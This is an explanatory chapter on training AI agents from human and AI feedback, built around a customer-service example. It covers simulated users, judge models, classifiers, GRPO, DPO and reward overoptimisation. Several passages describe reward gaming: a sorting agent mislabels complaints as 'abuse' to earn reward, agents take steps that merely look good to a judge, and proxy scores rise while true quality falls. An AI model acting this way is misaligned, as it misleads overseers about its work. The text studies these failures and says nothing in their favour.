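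The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended work such as creative writing, and made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. The company's agent handles both open-ended tasks and tasks with a correct answer. A realistic simulated customer may matter little for learning to find the right refund amount, but probably matters a lot for learning to calm an angry customer.

### How far simulated users differ from people

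Customer service offers the most direct comparison between people and simulators. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of service agents. Then 31 simulators played the customer in the same tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

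Most of the simulators made the agent's job too easy. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's messages. Simulators also tended to give all their details at once and complained less than people when something went wrong. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

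Fine-tuning didn't solve the problem here. Agents succeeded less often with the four specialised simulators than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions. One simulator sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Suh and colleagues, whose simulators only had to pursue a general goal in conversation. A simulated service customer has to remember an order number, keep to a budget and react to the agent's actions. The company would probably do best to fine-tune a capable model on its own support conversations and set some aside to check the result.

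The human comparison is also limited because the participants were playing customers and had no money of their own at stake. Real customers might be even less patient.

An automatic check on the outcome doesn't make up for an unrealistic user. τ-bench awards a point when the final database matches the expected one. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that earned no point to be successful, and 33% of those that earned a point to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. This disagreement is too large to ignore, even though people can be wrong about whether a task succeeded, especially when company policy forbids what they want.

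Making the simulator more difficult doesn't necessarily produce a better agent. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed random sentences from a simulated customer's replies before the agent saw them, without telling the simulator. An agent trained with complete replies succeeded in 53.9% of shopping tasks when replies were complete, but in only 41.2% when about four in ten sentences were missing. An agent trained with that many sentences missing did no better on the incomplete replies, succeeding in 39.2% of tasks.

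Telling agents to ask more questions didn't help much either. In a separate set of booking tasks, a prompt made them ask five times as often after an incomplete reply, but success changed by less than two points. Bao and colleagues suggest that the agents didn't recognise what they were missing. Ordinary training also gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a useful question earns the same reward as a pointless repeated search.

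In their solution, the agent keeps a hidden note of what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. Training then compares turns from different conversations whose notes describe the same situation. If two conversations both lack an order number, and the agent asks for it in one but repeats a failed search in the other, comparing the outcomes can show which action was more useful. With incomplete replies, this raised success on the booking tasks from 74.8% to 81.5%. On the shopping tasks, success was 42.7%, only 1.5 points above ordinary training with complete replies. Results varied by up to six points between repeated runs of one configuration, so the shopping result is weak evidence of an improvement.

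### Learning from the next reply or tool result

Real users and tools produce feedback whenever an agent is in use. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses whatever follows an agent's action as a training signal, such as a user's reply, an error message or a test result. The name comes from OpenClaw, a personal agent that can run on a user's own computer.

A judge model reads the action and what came next, and votes several times on whether the action was good (+1), bad (−1) or unclear (0). The majority vote becomes the reward. If the next message also explains what the agent should have done, the judge turns the explanation into a short hint. In the running example, "I want my money, not a ticket" might produce a reward of −1 and the hint "offer the refund before opening a ticket".

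The system then adds the hint to the original prompt and measures how this changes the probabilities of the next words. Suppose the hint raises the probability of "refund" at one point in the reply from 0.4 to 0.8. Training then raises the probability that the policy gives "refund" without the hint, so that the agent will later offer a refund unprompted. The size of the update depends partly on the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, here $\ln(0.8/0.4) \approx 0.69$. In the experiments with personal agents, the system capped this difference at 1, because a few extreme values could otherwise destabilise training.

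To test the system, Wang and colleagues simulated three users who gave the agent tasks based on school mathematics problems. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The researchers measured how many sessions passed before the agent's first reply satisfied the user three times in a row.

| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
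|---|---|---|
| Rewards and hints | 10.3 sessions | 15.0 sessions |
| Rewards only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores memories instead of retraining | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Hints contain more information than a score, but few replies include a usable hint, so combining hints and scores works best. When each user had a separate model, though, the combination was no faster than storing memories, which is a simpler way to personalise an agent. The preferences were also easy to detect, such as the teaching assistant's rejection of any grading shorter than 100 tokens. Real users change their minds and often leave without explaining why, so these session counts may not apply to them.

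OpenClaw-RL mixes human and entity feedback in a single stream. A real customer's complaint and a payment system error can both become −1, and the number alone doesn't identify the source. The company should record the source with each reward, because the two kinds of feedback can conflict. A customer who receives a refund she wasn't owed may reply "Perfect, thank you", which the judge would probably score as +1, even though the payment script would flag the refund as a mistake.

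## Using feedback to teach an agent categories

The company's agent must sort each message before acting on it, so it must learn in training what counts as a refund request, a technical fault or abuse. It can learn this from labelled examples or from rewards, and the two methods may teach it different categories even when the messages are the same. Two sources of reward can also teach different categories.

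### What a reward leaves out

A label gives the agent the right category whatever it would have chosen, while a reward shows only whether its choice was good. Suppose a message is abusive, but the agent gives "refund" a probability of 0.5, "technical fault" 0.4 and "abuse" 0.1. Training adjusts the internal scores behind these probabilities. The table shows the relative size of one adjustment using a label, and of one using a simple reinforcement learning method after the agent chose "technical fault" and received a reward of −1.

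| Category | Probability | Change after the label "abuse" | Change after −1 for "technical fault" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Technical fault | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Abuse | 0.1 | +0.9 | +0.1 |

The penalty makes "technical fault" less likely, but it mostly raises the probability of "refund", which is also wrong. To discover that "abuse" is right, the agent has to happen to choose it, which it does about one time in ten. If the probability had started at 0.001, the discovery would take about a thousand tries on similar messages. It therefore helps to start with some labelled examples and use rewards afterwards.

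Feedback from real use can also be lopsided. A customer will probably complain if the agent wrongly restricts her account, but a threat that the agent lets through may go unreported. The agent then gets many penalties for wrong restrictions and few for missed threats. Supervisors could correct this by checking a random sample of the messages the agent let through.

### How the size of a reward moves the boundary

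Unlike a plain label, a reward can reflect how much each mistake matters. Suppose the agent only has to decide whether to flag a message as abuse, and let $p$ be the probability that the message is abusive. If every right call earns +1 and every wrong one −1, the expected rewards are

$$\text{flag: } p - (1-p) = 2p - 1 \qquad \text{pass: } (1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$$

Flagging earns more when $p$ is above 50%. Now suppose that missing abuse costs 5 and everything else stays the same. The expected reward for letting the message pass becomes $(1-p) - 5p = 1 - 6p$, and flagging earns more when

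$$2p - 1 > 1 - 6p, \qquad p > 0.25$$

In general, let $H$ be how much more the agent earns by passing a harmless message than by flagging it, and $M$ how much more it earns by flagging an abusive message than by passing it. The threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{H}{H + M}$$

In the example, $H = 1 - (-1) = 2$ and $M = 1 - (-5) = 6$, so the threshold is 2/8, or 25%. If wrongly restricting a customer scored −5 and missing abuse scored −1, the threshold would be 75%.

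This can happen without the agent calculating any probabilities. Suppose 100 messages use similar wording and 40 of them are real threats. If each correct decision scores +1 and each mistake −1, flagging them all scores 40 − 60 = −20 and passing them all scores 60 − 40 = +20, so the agent learns to let them through. If a missed threat scores −5 instead, passing them all scores 60 − 200 = −140, while flagging them all still scores −20. The agent then learns to treat this wording as abuse, although most people who use it are harmless.

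A human rater and an AI judge can agree on every clear case and still teach an agent different categories. Suppose the rater thinks that missing a threat is five times as bad as any other mistake, while the judge gives all mistakes equal weight. Both pass a message with a 2% chance of being a threat and flag one with a 95% chance. But if a customer writes "I know where your office is", and there is a 40% chance that this is a threat, the rater flags it and the judge doesn't. A test made up of clear cases would miss this difference, so a company should compare its sources of feedback on borderline messages and ask them directly how bad each kind of mistake would be.

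The company could also keep the probability that a message is a threat separate from how much each kind of mistake matters. A classifier trained on labels can output the probability, and the company can move the threshold whenever its priorities change. An agent trained on rewards has those priorities built into its behaviour, so changing them usually means training it again. Keeping the two separate works only if the probabilities are accurate, so that about 40% of the messages rated at 40% are threats.

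### Where people and language models disagree

Early evidence favoured language models as annotators. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT and online workers sort 6,183 tweets and news articles by relevance, topic, stance and framing. ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than the workers, and about thirty times cheaper. Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% or 97% of the time, depending on the randomness setting. Two trained research assistants agreed 79% of the time, and two online workers agreed 56% of the time.

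High consistency didn't guarantee accuracy. On one set of tweets from 2023, ChatGPT was right only 59% of the time about whether a tweet concerned content moderation. It struggled with tweets about particular users being suspended, which the researchers attribute to a lack of examples in the prompt. They also measured accuracy only on texts where two research assistants had agreed, so they learned little about how accurate ChatGPT is on borderline cases.

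Borderline cases are central to *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of hostility towards immigrants in German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties. Annotators had to distinguish this hostility from criticism of immigration policy. When a pilot study asked them to do so in a single question, they agreed only slightly more than by chance (kappa 0.175). The researchers then asked two questions: whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement among people rose to between 0.43 and 0.49, on a similar scale.

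The researchers used the labels to train small classifiers and tested them against the majority judgement of several people. Classifiers trained on 3,800 labels from GPT-5.2 did about as well as those trained on 3,800 human labels. With 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2, three of the four types of classifier did better than with the 3,800 human labels. The larger set cost $28, compared with $316 for the human labels.

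These overall results don't show the large differences on particular subjects. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model labelled comments anti-immigrant than people did.

| Subject of the comment | GPT-5.2, one question | GPT-5.2, two questions | Qwen3.5, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare and economic competition | +28.7 | +0.7 | +15.9 |
| Rejection of immigrants (only 22 comments) | +31.8 | 0.0 | +36 |
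| Border control | +45.1 | +49.0 | +54.9 |

When asked a single question, GPT-5.2 tended to flag any comment that combined words about immigration with a negative tone. Separating the questions mostly solved this for GPT-5.2, except in comments about border control, which often combine those words with hostility. Every version of both models flagged too many of these comments. The company could likewise split the question about customers who swear, asking the judge first whether the message mentions harm to a person, and then whether the writer threatens to cause it.

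Training on AI labels also made the classifiers more confident when they were wrong. Classifiers trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2–14% of their errors, compared with 11–30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. If a company sends only low-confidence cases to its supervisors, more errors will go unnoticed. The human standard is limited too, since it came from six people, all living in Germany and most of them white.

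Sarcasm and emotion are harder to label. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) compared how three models and three people judged whether passages expressed particular emotions. For sarcasm, all three models agreed on 94.0% of passages, while all three people agreed on only 24.7%. The models' majority label matched the people's majority label 57.3% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

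*MultiSoc-4D* (2026) found that four models reading Bengali social media agreed on sarcasm at almost exactly chance level, scoring −0.001, compared with 0.56 for positive or negative sentiment. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 94%, because the Bengali score subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Models that nearly always answer "not sarcastic" will agree on most posts but still score close to zero, and the models in that study did rely heavily on default labels.

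Language models sometimes label subtle categories at least as well as people do. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) used a linguistic scheme that separates expressions of feeling, judgements of people's behaviour and appreciation of things. Trained students agreed poorly on judgements of behaviour, with a score of at most 0.19. Language models agreed with the senior researcher more than the students did in all three categories. Treating one expert as the standard makes sense for a technical category that she defined, but less so for a category like rudeness, where customers' own reactions matter.

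### Teaching a category from a written definition

A developer can also teach a category without having anyone label individual examples. Some AI companies do this for safety classifiers, which are separate models that check requests or replies and block harmful ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an announcement of one such system, gives a simple example of a written boundary: the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, the accompanying paper, describe the method:

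1. Developers write a constitution that lists harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes obtaining restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry.
2. A language model writes requests and replies covering both lists, and the definition determines how each example is labelled.
3. Models translate and rephrase the examples to make them more varied.
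4. One classifier learns to check requests and another to check replies as the assistant writes them. Both also train on a pool of ordinary harmless conversations.
5. The developers choose thresholds that block as many harmful requests as possible while keeping wrong refusals below fixed limits.

This is supervised learning, so the classifier learns from correct answers rather than by trial and error, but the labels are still entity feedback.

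In a test on synthetic prompts designed to get past safeguards, the assistant alone let 86% through, and adding the classifiers reduced this to 4.4%. The rate of wrong refusals depended heavily on how close a request was to the forbidden subject.

| Harmless requests | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary conversations | 0.38 points more than without classifiers, not statistically significant |
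| Users' chemistry questions | 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% that the assistant refused by itself |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam | 1.5% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level exam | 26.05% |

The average rate of wrong refusals over ordinary traffic is reassuring for most users but not for chemists. Among classifiers equally good at catching harmful requests, larger ones wrongly refused fewer of the exam questions, so part of the problem was probably that the classifiers didn't understand advanced chemistry.

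Including examples from the harmless list also improved detection of harmful content by over 40%. A classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a lower threshold without refusing more of it. Classifiers built on a model that had already had safety training did worse than those built on a model without it, possibly because the safety-trained model had already learned a different category of harm. For example, it might treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, while this constitution covered only chemical weapons.

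Anthropic later reduced wrong refusals further. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that a newer system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop from the original system. A first check that takes little compute screens every conversation and sends only suspicious ones to a more accurate check. The first check can use a very low threshold because a false alarm leads to another check instead of a refusal. If the penalty for a false alarm in the threshold formula is 0.1 instead of 2, and $M$ is still 6, the threshold falls from 25% to $0.1/6.1$, or about 1.6%.

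When a category is rare, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even if its error rate is very low. Suppose the company checks a million messages, 100 of which are threats. A classifier that catches 95% of threats and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages will flag 95 threats and about 500 harmless messages. About 84% of its flags are wrong, so the company shouldn't automatically restrict an account because of a single flag.

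*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, is an open version of the method with a particular focus on the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. It divides 46 policies into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the training data includes harmless counterparts with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. The company in the running example could pair "I'm going to kill this subscription" with "I'm going to kill whoever charged me". Averaged over seven public tests, the smaller HaloGuard model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. These are the developer's own figures, and they aren't comparable with Anthropic's because the tests and the definitions of harm differ.

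### Categories that form between agents

Agents can also develop categories without labels or definitions, using only a partner's success or failure. Luc Steels and Tony Belpaeme studied this with colours in 2005. *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (2020) describes a colour naming game in which two robots face the same objects. The robots start with no words or colour concepts. The speaker chooses an object and names its colour, inventing a category and a word if it has none that fit. The listener then tries to identify the object.

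If the listener fails, both agents weaken the link they used between the word and the colour. Without this kind of adjustment, the agents' categories never align and their vocabularies become enormous. The robots can't avoid the problem by sending each other raw camera readings, because they see the objects from different angles and in slightly different light.

Later work used neural networks and graded rewards. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) gives the reward that Kågebäck and colleagues used in 2020. If the speaker means colour $c$ and the listener guesses $\hat{c}$, both earn

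$$r(c, \hat{c}) = e^{-\gamma \lVert x_c - x_{\hat{c}} \rVert^2}$$

Here $x_c$ is the colour's position in CIELAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look to people, and $\gamma$ sets how precise the guess must be. With $\gamma = 0.001$, a guess 10 units away gets a reward of about 0.90, and one 50 units away gets about 0.08. The agents lose little reward by confusing two shades of blue but a lot by confusing blue with yellow, and this encourages them to give similar colours the same name. If $\gamma$ is very large, only an exact guess is rewarded, and if it is zero, every guess gets the same reward, so the agents learn nothing.

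Chaabouni and colleagues reported in 2021 that neural networks playing games like this develop efficient colour-naming systems, as humans tend to. A system is efficient if its words convey colours accurately for the number of distinctions they make. The 2023 paper added generations to the game. Each new speaker learns names from the previous speaker's examples, plays the game, and then supplies examples for the next speaker.

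Efficient categories aren't necessarily human ones, though. In *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2022), agents merged categories such as yellow and orange as the researchers penalised complex communication more heavily. To match the colour names of different human languages, the researchers had to adjust this penalty gradually. The colour games also rely partly on human perception, since CIELAB is based on human vision. Agents whose reward used another measure of distance might divide the colours quite differently.

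### Naming conventions in groups of language models

Language models can settle on shared names without any training. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; journal version 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran a naming game with groups of 24 agents based on the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but never mentioned a wider group.

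Every group settled on a single letter, within 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of 200 also reached agreement. The record of successes and failures existed only in the prompt, so this wasn't training, and deleting the record would remove the convention. The letters didn't refer to anything, so the agents agreed on a name but not on a category.

The choice of letter wasn't random, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In games with only two letters, an agent almost always kept its letter after a success and switched after a failure. But by the third interaction, its choices began to favour one letter, and the group usually settled on that one. Testing one agent at a time would have missed this bias. A small but sufficient number of agents that always used the other letter could overturn an established convention, and conventions using the less favoured letter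 were easier to overturn.

### Human usage and what works between agents

Human feedback teaches an agent to use a category as people use the word, while peer feedback teaches it to use the category in whatever way helps the agents coordinate. Suppose the company's sorting agent passes each message to one of three specialist agents, and it and the chosen specialist each get a reward of 1 if the customer's problem is solved. The abuse specialist is also very good at answering long, confused complaints. The sorting agent gets more reward by sending it those complaints, so it starts to classify them as "abuse". The agents coordinate well, but a manager who sees the "abuse" count double this month will wrongly conclude that abuse has increased.

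The two kinds of feedback are more likely to produce the same categories when agents and people have similar tasks, detect similar differences and face similar consequences for mistakes. If the abuse specialist could only restrict accounts, sending it long complaints would fail, which would give the sorting agent a reason to keep the category narrow.

### Language drift

Agents that start with human language can also move away from it. According to *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), this usually happens when developers train an agent on human text and then fine-tune it to complete a task with a partner. Because the reward depends only on the task, the agent slowly loses the grammar and meaning of the original language.

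The drift can affect grammar, meaning or both. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) rewarded agents for describing pictures so that a partner could identify them. Without a constraint, one agent's description turned into "it is camping camping", followed by more repetition. With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, it wrote "mike is sitting on the tent", which is good English, but "on" was wrong. The researchers measured loss of fluency by the probability a separate language model assigned to each message, so a fluent but false description can easily pass the test.

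*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) found a similar weakness in a translation game. Rewarding messages that a language model scored as natural reduced the drift somewhat, but didn't preserve the messages' meaning and encouraged the agents to overuse common grammatical words. Also requiring messages to correspond to images preserved grammar and meaning best, and gave the best communication between the agents. The images tied the words to the world in a way that didn't depend on the partner.

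Lu and colleagues' seeded iterated learning needs no such outside connection. It copies the current agent to make a teacher, trains the teacher on the task, has the original agent imitate the teacher's examples, and then repeats the cycle. This reduced drift and improved task performance in a simple signalling game and a translation game. The 2023 review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* describes a later version that also keeps training the agents on human examples.

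A developer can leave the language model unchanged by having it write several candidate messages and using the task reward only to choose among them. The agent then can't invent a new vocabulary, but it may still choose misleading messages if its partner's responses to them earn reward.

These experiments used much smaller models than today's, so current agents may drift by a different amount. Checking for drift takes fairly little work. Each month, the company could ask supervisors who haven't seen the agent's decisions to sort 200 random messages, with extra ones from the "abuse" category. If the agent's reward is rising while its agreement with the supervisors falls, its categories are probably drifting away from theirs.

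## Using feedback to train behaviour, and when to stop

A judgement changes an agent's behaviour only when training uses it to adjust the probabilities of the agent's outputs. The developer chooses how strongly each score moves those probabilities and how long training runs. Knowing when to stop is hard because a policy trained too long on an imperfect reward can get worse while its measured reward keeps rising.

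### How far a reward should move the policy

The standard objective is the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and is zero if they are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution:

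$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Each output's reference probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and dividing by the total, $Z(x)$, makes the results add up to 1.

Suppose the company's agent is equally likely to offer a refund or open a ticket, the refund's reward is 1 higher, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The refund's probability becomes

$$\frac{e^{1/0.5}}{e^{1/0.5} + 1} = \frac{7.39}{8.39} \approx 88\%$$

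The table shows why the best policy still opens a ticket 12% of the time. The refund earns 1 and the ticket 0.

| Probability of the refund | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (reference policy) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The effect of a reward also depends on the starting probabilities. If the reference policy offered the refund 1% of the time, the same reward would raise that to only 7%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would raise it to more than 99%. A low $\beta$ therefore helps an agent learn unusual behaviour, but it raises the probability of an unusual reply just as much when the reward model has overrated it.

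### Group-relative updates

Developers can't calculate this solution directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every reply the model could write. Instead, they sample some replies and adjust the policy a little at a time. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in early work, limits the size of each update. It also trains a value function to predict the reward, and reinforces replies that score higher than predicted.

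Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no value function. It samples several replies to the same message and compares each one's reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

A reply's advantage is its score minus the mean score of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. If an AI judge scores four replies 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.21. The advantages are 1.41, 0.47, −0.94 and −0.94, so training makes the first two replies more likely and the last two less likely.

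Scores of 0.50, 0.48, 0.45 and 0.45 would give the same advantages, even though the judge scored those replies almost equally. Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel a reward that a developer added on purpose. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) describes training AI judges with a bonus for reaching the right verdict whichever story came first. The bonus doubled the reward of every correct verdict in a group, so the division removed it and it had almost no effect on training.

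A group whose rewards are all equal teaches the policy nothing. With a pass-or-fail reward, a success rate of $p$ and $N$ attempts, this happens with probability

$$p^N + (1-p)^N$$

In groups of eight attempts, all eight succeed in 43% of groups if the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and all eight fail in 66% of groups if it succeeds 5% of the time. Messages of medium difficulty are therefore the most efficient to train on, because more of their groups contain both successes and failures.

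### Training directly on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above to find the difference in reward that would justify the policy's current probabilities. For a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, this is

$$r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

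In the refund example, $0.5 \times [\ln(0.88/0.5) - \ln(0.12/0.5)]$ is about 1, the difference we started with. $Z(x)$ cancels because it is the same for both replies. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry model and adjusts the policy until the model predicts the recorded preferences well.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is much simpler than reinforcement learning, but Liu and colleagues note that an explicit reward model can be the better choice when data is scarce or the model's assumptions may be wrong. Basic DPO also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, which may contain few replies like those the policy now produces. Online DPO avoids this by repeatedly sampling two new replies from the policy and asking a judge to choose the better one.

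### Spreading one judgement over many steps

The agent may take a dozen steps to settle a dispute, and a supervisor may see only that the right refund arrived. Ordinary training then gives every step the same credit, a problem Bao and colleagues tried to solve.

A value function can help divide the credit. Gehring and colleagues estimated the expected reward before each of the model's responses, then subtracted that estimate from the reward that followed. The table shows this calculation for a dispute that ends successfully, with a reward of 1. The last column shows an alternative that rewards each step for how much it changes the estimate.

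| Step | Estimated chance of success beforehand | Final reward minus estimate | Change in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the order under the wrong name | 0.4 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Asks for the order number | 0.3 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Issues the refund | 0.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The outcome reward gives the failed search a lot of credit because the conversation happened to end well, but this evens out over many conversations. If only 30% of disputes succeed after such a search, its average credit is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, the same as in the last column. Outcome rewards can therefore train the right behaviour, but they need more attempts.

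Step rewards train an agent faster only if the step judgements are sound. They also require more judgements, since sixteen attempts at a twelve-step task need 192 step judgements instead of sixteen outcome judgements. An agent may also learn to take steps that look sensible to the judge but don't solve the problem. Outcome rewards leave the agent free to find a better route, but they also reward it for guessing the correct refund.

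It is often practical to combine a reward for the outcome with a small deduction for specific behaviour. Gehring and colleagues added their small deduction for invalid code to the outcome reward because, in early experiments, the model sometimes wrote such code in its earlier attempts. The company could reward the final refund and deduct a little whenever the agent asks for information the customer has already given.

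### Learning from execution feedback

The 2024 work by Gehring and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest because its models are old, but it shows what this kind of training can teach. Without the private tests, a model could have copied the expected answers from the public test results into its next program.

The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, improved only at using the feedback. Its success rate with test results between attempts rose from 10.5% to 16.0%, while its success rate with three independent attempts fell from 11.8% to 9.7%. The larger model improved in both settings.

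To check that the models were using the test results, the researchers replaced those results with ones from a faulty solution to an unrelated problem. The trained models then repaired far fewer errors. Trained models also made larger changes to their programs than untrained models, which often repeated their previous program. The larger model's gains carried over to HumanEval+, a different set of programming problems, where its success rate rose from 75.0% to 80.4%.

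### Learning from written feedback

A coding agent can run tests whenever it works, but the company's agent won't have a supervisor's critique when it answers a real customer. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* tested whether training with critiques could improve a model's first attempt when no critique is available.

The learner was Llama 3.1 8B, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. The learner answered a question, read the critique and answered again. The researchers tried two ways of using this exchange, both alongside ordinary rewards:

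- In self-distillation, the learner trains to give its second answer in response to the original question, as if it had never seen the critique.
- In feedback modelling, the learner also trains to predict the critique, which teaches it to recognise what is wrong with an answer.

Self-distillation needs a different baseline from ordinary GRPO. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right and the critiques make all eight second attempts right. Comparing the second attempts with their own average gives each an advantage of zero, although all eight are good training examples. The researchers instead subtracted the average of the first attempts, which gives each second attempt an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

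The table shows first-attempt results, without any critique. Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, and LitBench is a story-writing task that an AI judge scored from 1 to 10.

| Training | Knights and Knaves | Binary Matrix puzzles | MATH500 | LitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 0.1% | 37.6% | 4.2 |
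| GRPO, one attempt | 37.3% | 12.5% | 55.8% | 6.8 |
| GRPO, two attempts with a critique between | 35.2% | 95.0% | 57.8% | 6.4 |
| Self-distillation | 80.2% | 97.6% | 59.8% | 8.8 |
| Feedback modelling | 88.0% | 97.8% | 63.6% | 8.4 |

Including critiques in the conversation helped a great deal with one kind of puzzle but did little for the other tasks. The two new methods did better on all four tasks, although the gain in mathematics was modest. Self-distillation worked much less well when the researchers replaced each critique with a bare verdict of correct or incorrect.

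The critic was about 30 times the size of the learner, so some of the gain may come from knowledge transferred from a stronger model, as in the comparisons by Sharma and colleagues. The test with bare verdicts can't rule this out, because it removed the explanation and the stronger model's knowledge at the same time. A company whose supervisors write critiques would also pass on their knowledge, which helps as long as the critiques are right.

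*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* orders training methods by how much of a written judgement they keep, from whole critiques, through judgements of individual steps, to a single number. The number is the easiest to collect and use, but the agent can't learn from it that its apology was good and the amount was wrong.

### Why a rising reward can mean worse behaviour

Overoptimisation means training past the point where a higher measured reward still means better output. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the classic measurements. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then trained policies to maximise a proxy's score and tracked the gold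 score as well.

Both scores rose at first. Later the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score continued to rise. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

$$R = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7. It falls to 0.98 when $d$ is 5, and reaches zero when $d$ is about 7.4, so the policy is then no better than when it started.

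Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed around zero with equal variance. An output with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected gold score of 2, and one with a proxy score of 6 has an expected gold score of 3. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but outputs with higher proxy scores are still better on average. For the gold score to fall, the proxy must make more damaging errors, such as giving very high scores to strange outputs that were rare or absent in its training data. Optimisation makes this worse by moving the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

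More comparisons and larger reward models gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy benefited less from training but overoptimised no more than a smaller one. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier and didn't raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

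Switching to another kind of feedback doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which a correction for length didn't prevent. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with rubrics. In a run on medical questions, the independent score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score used in training rose to 72%.

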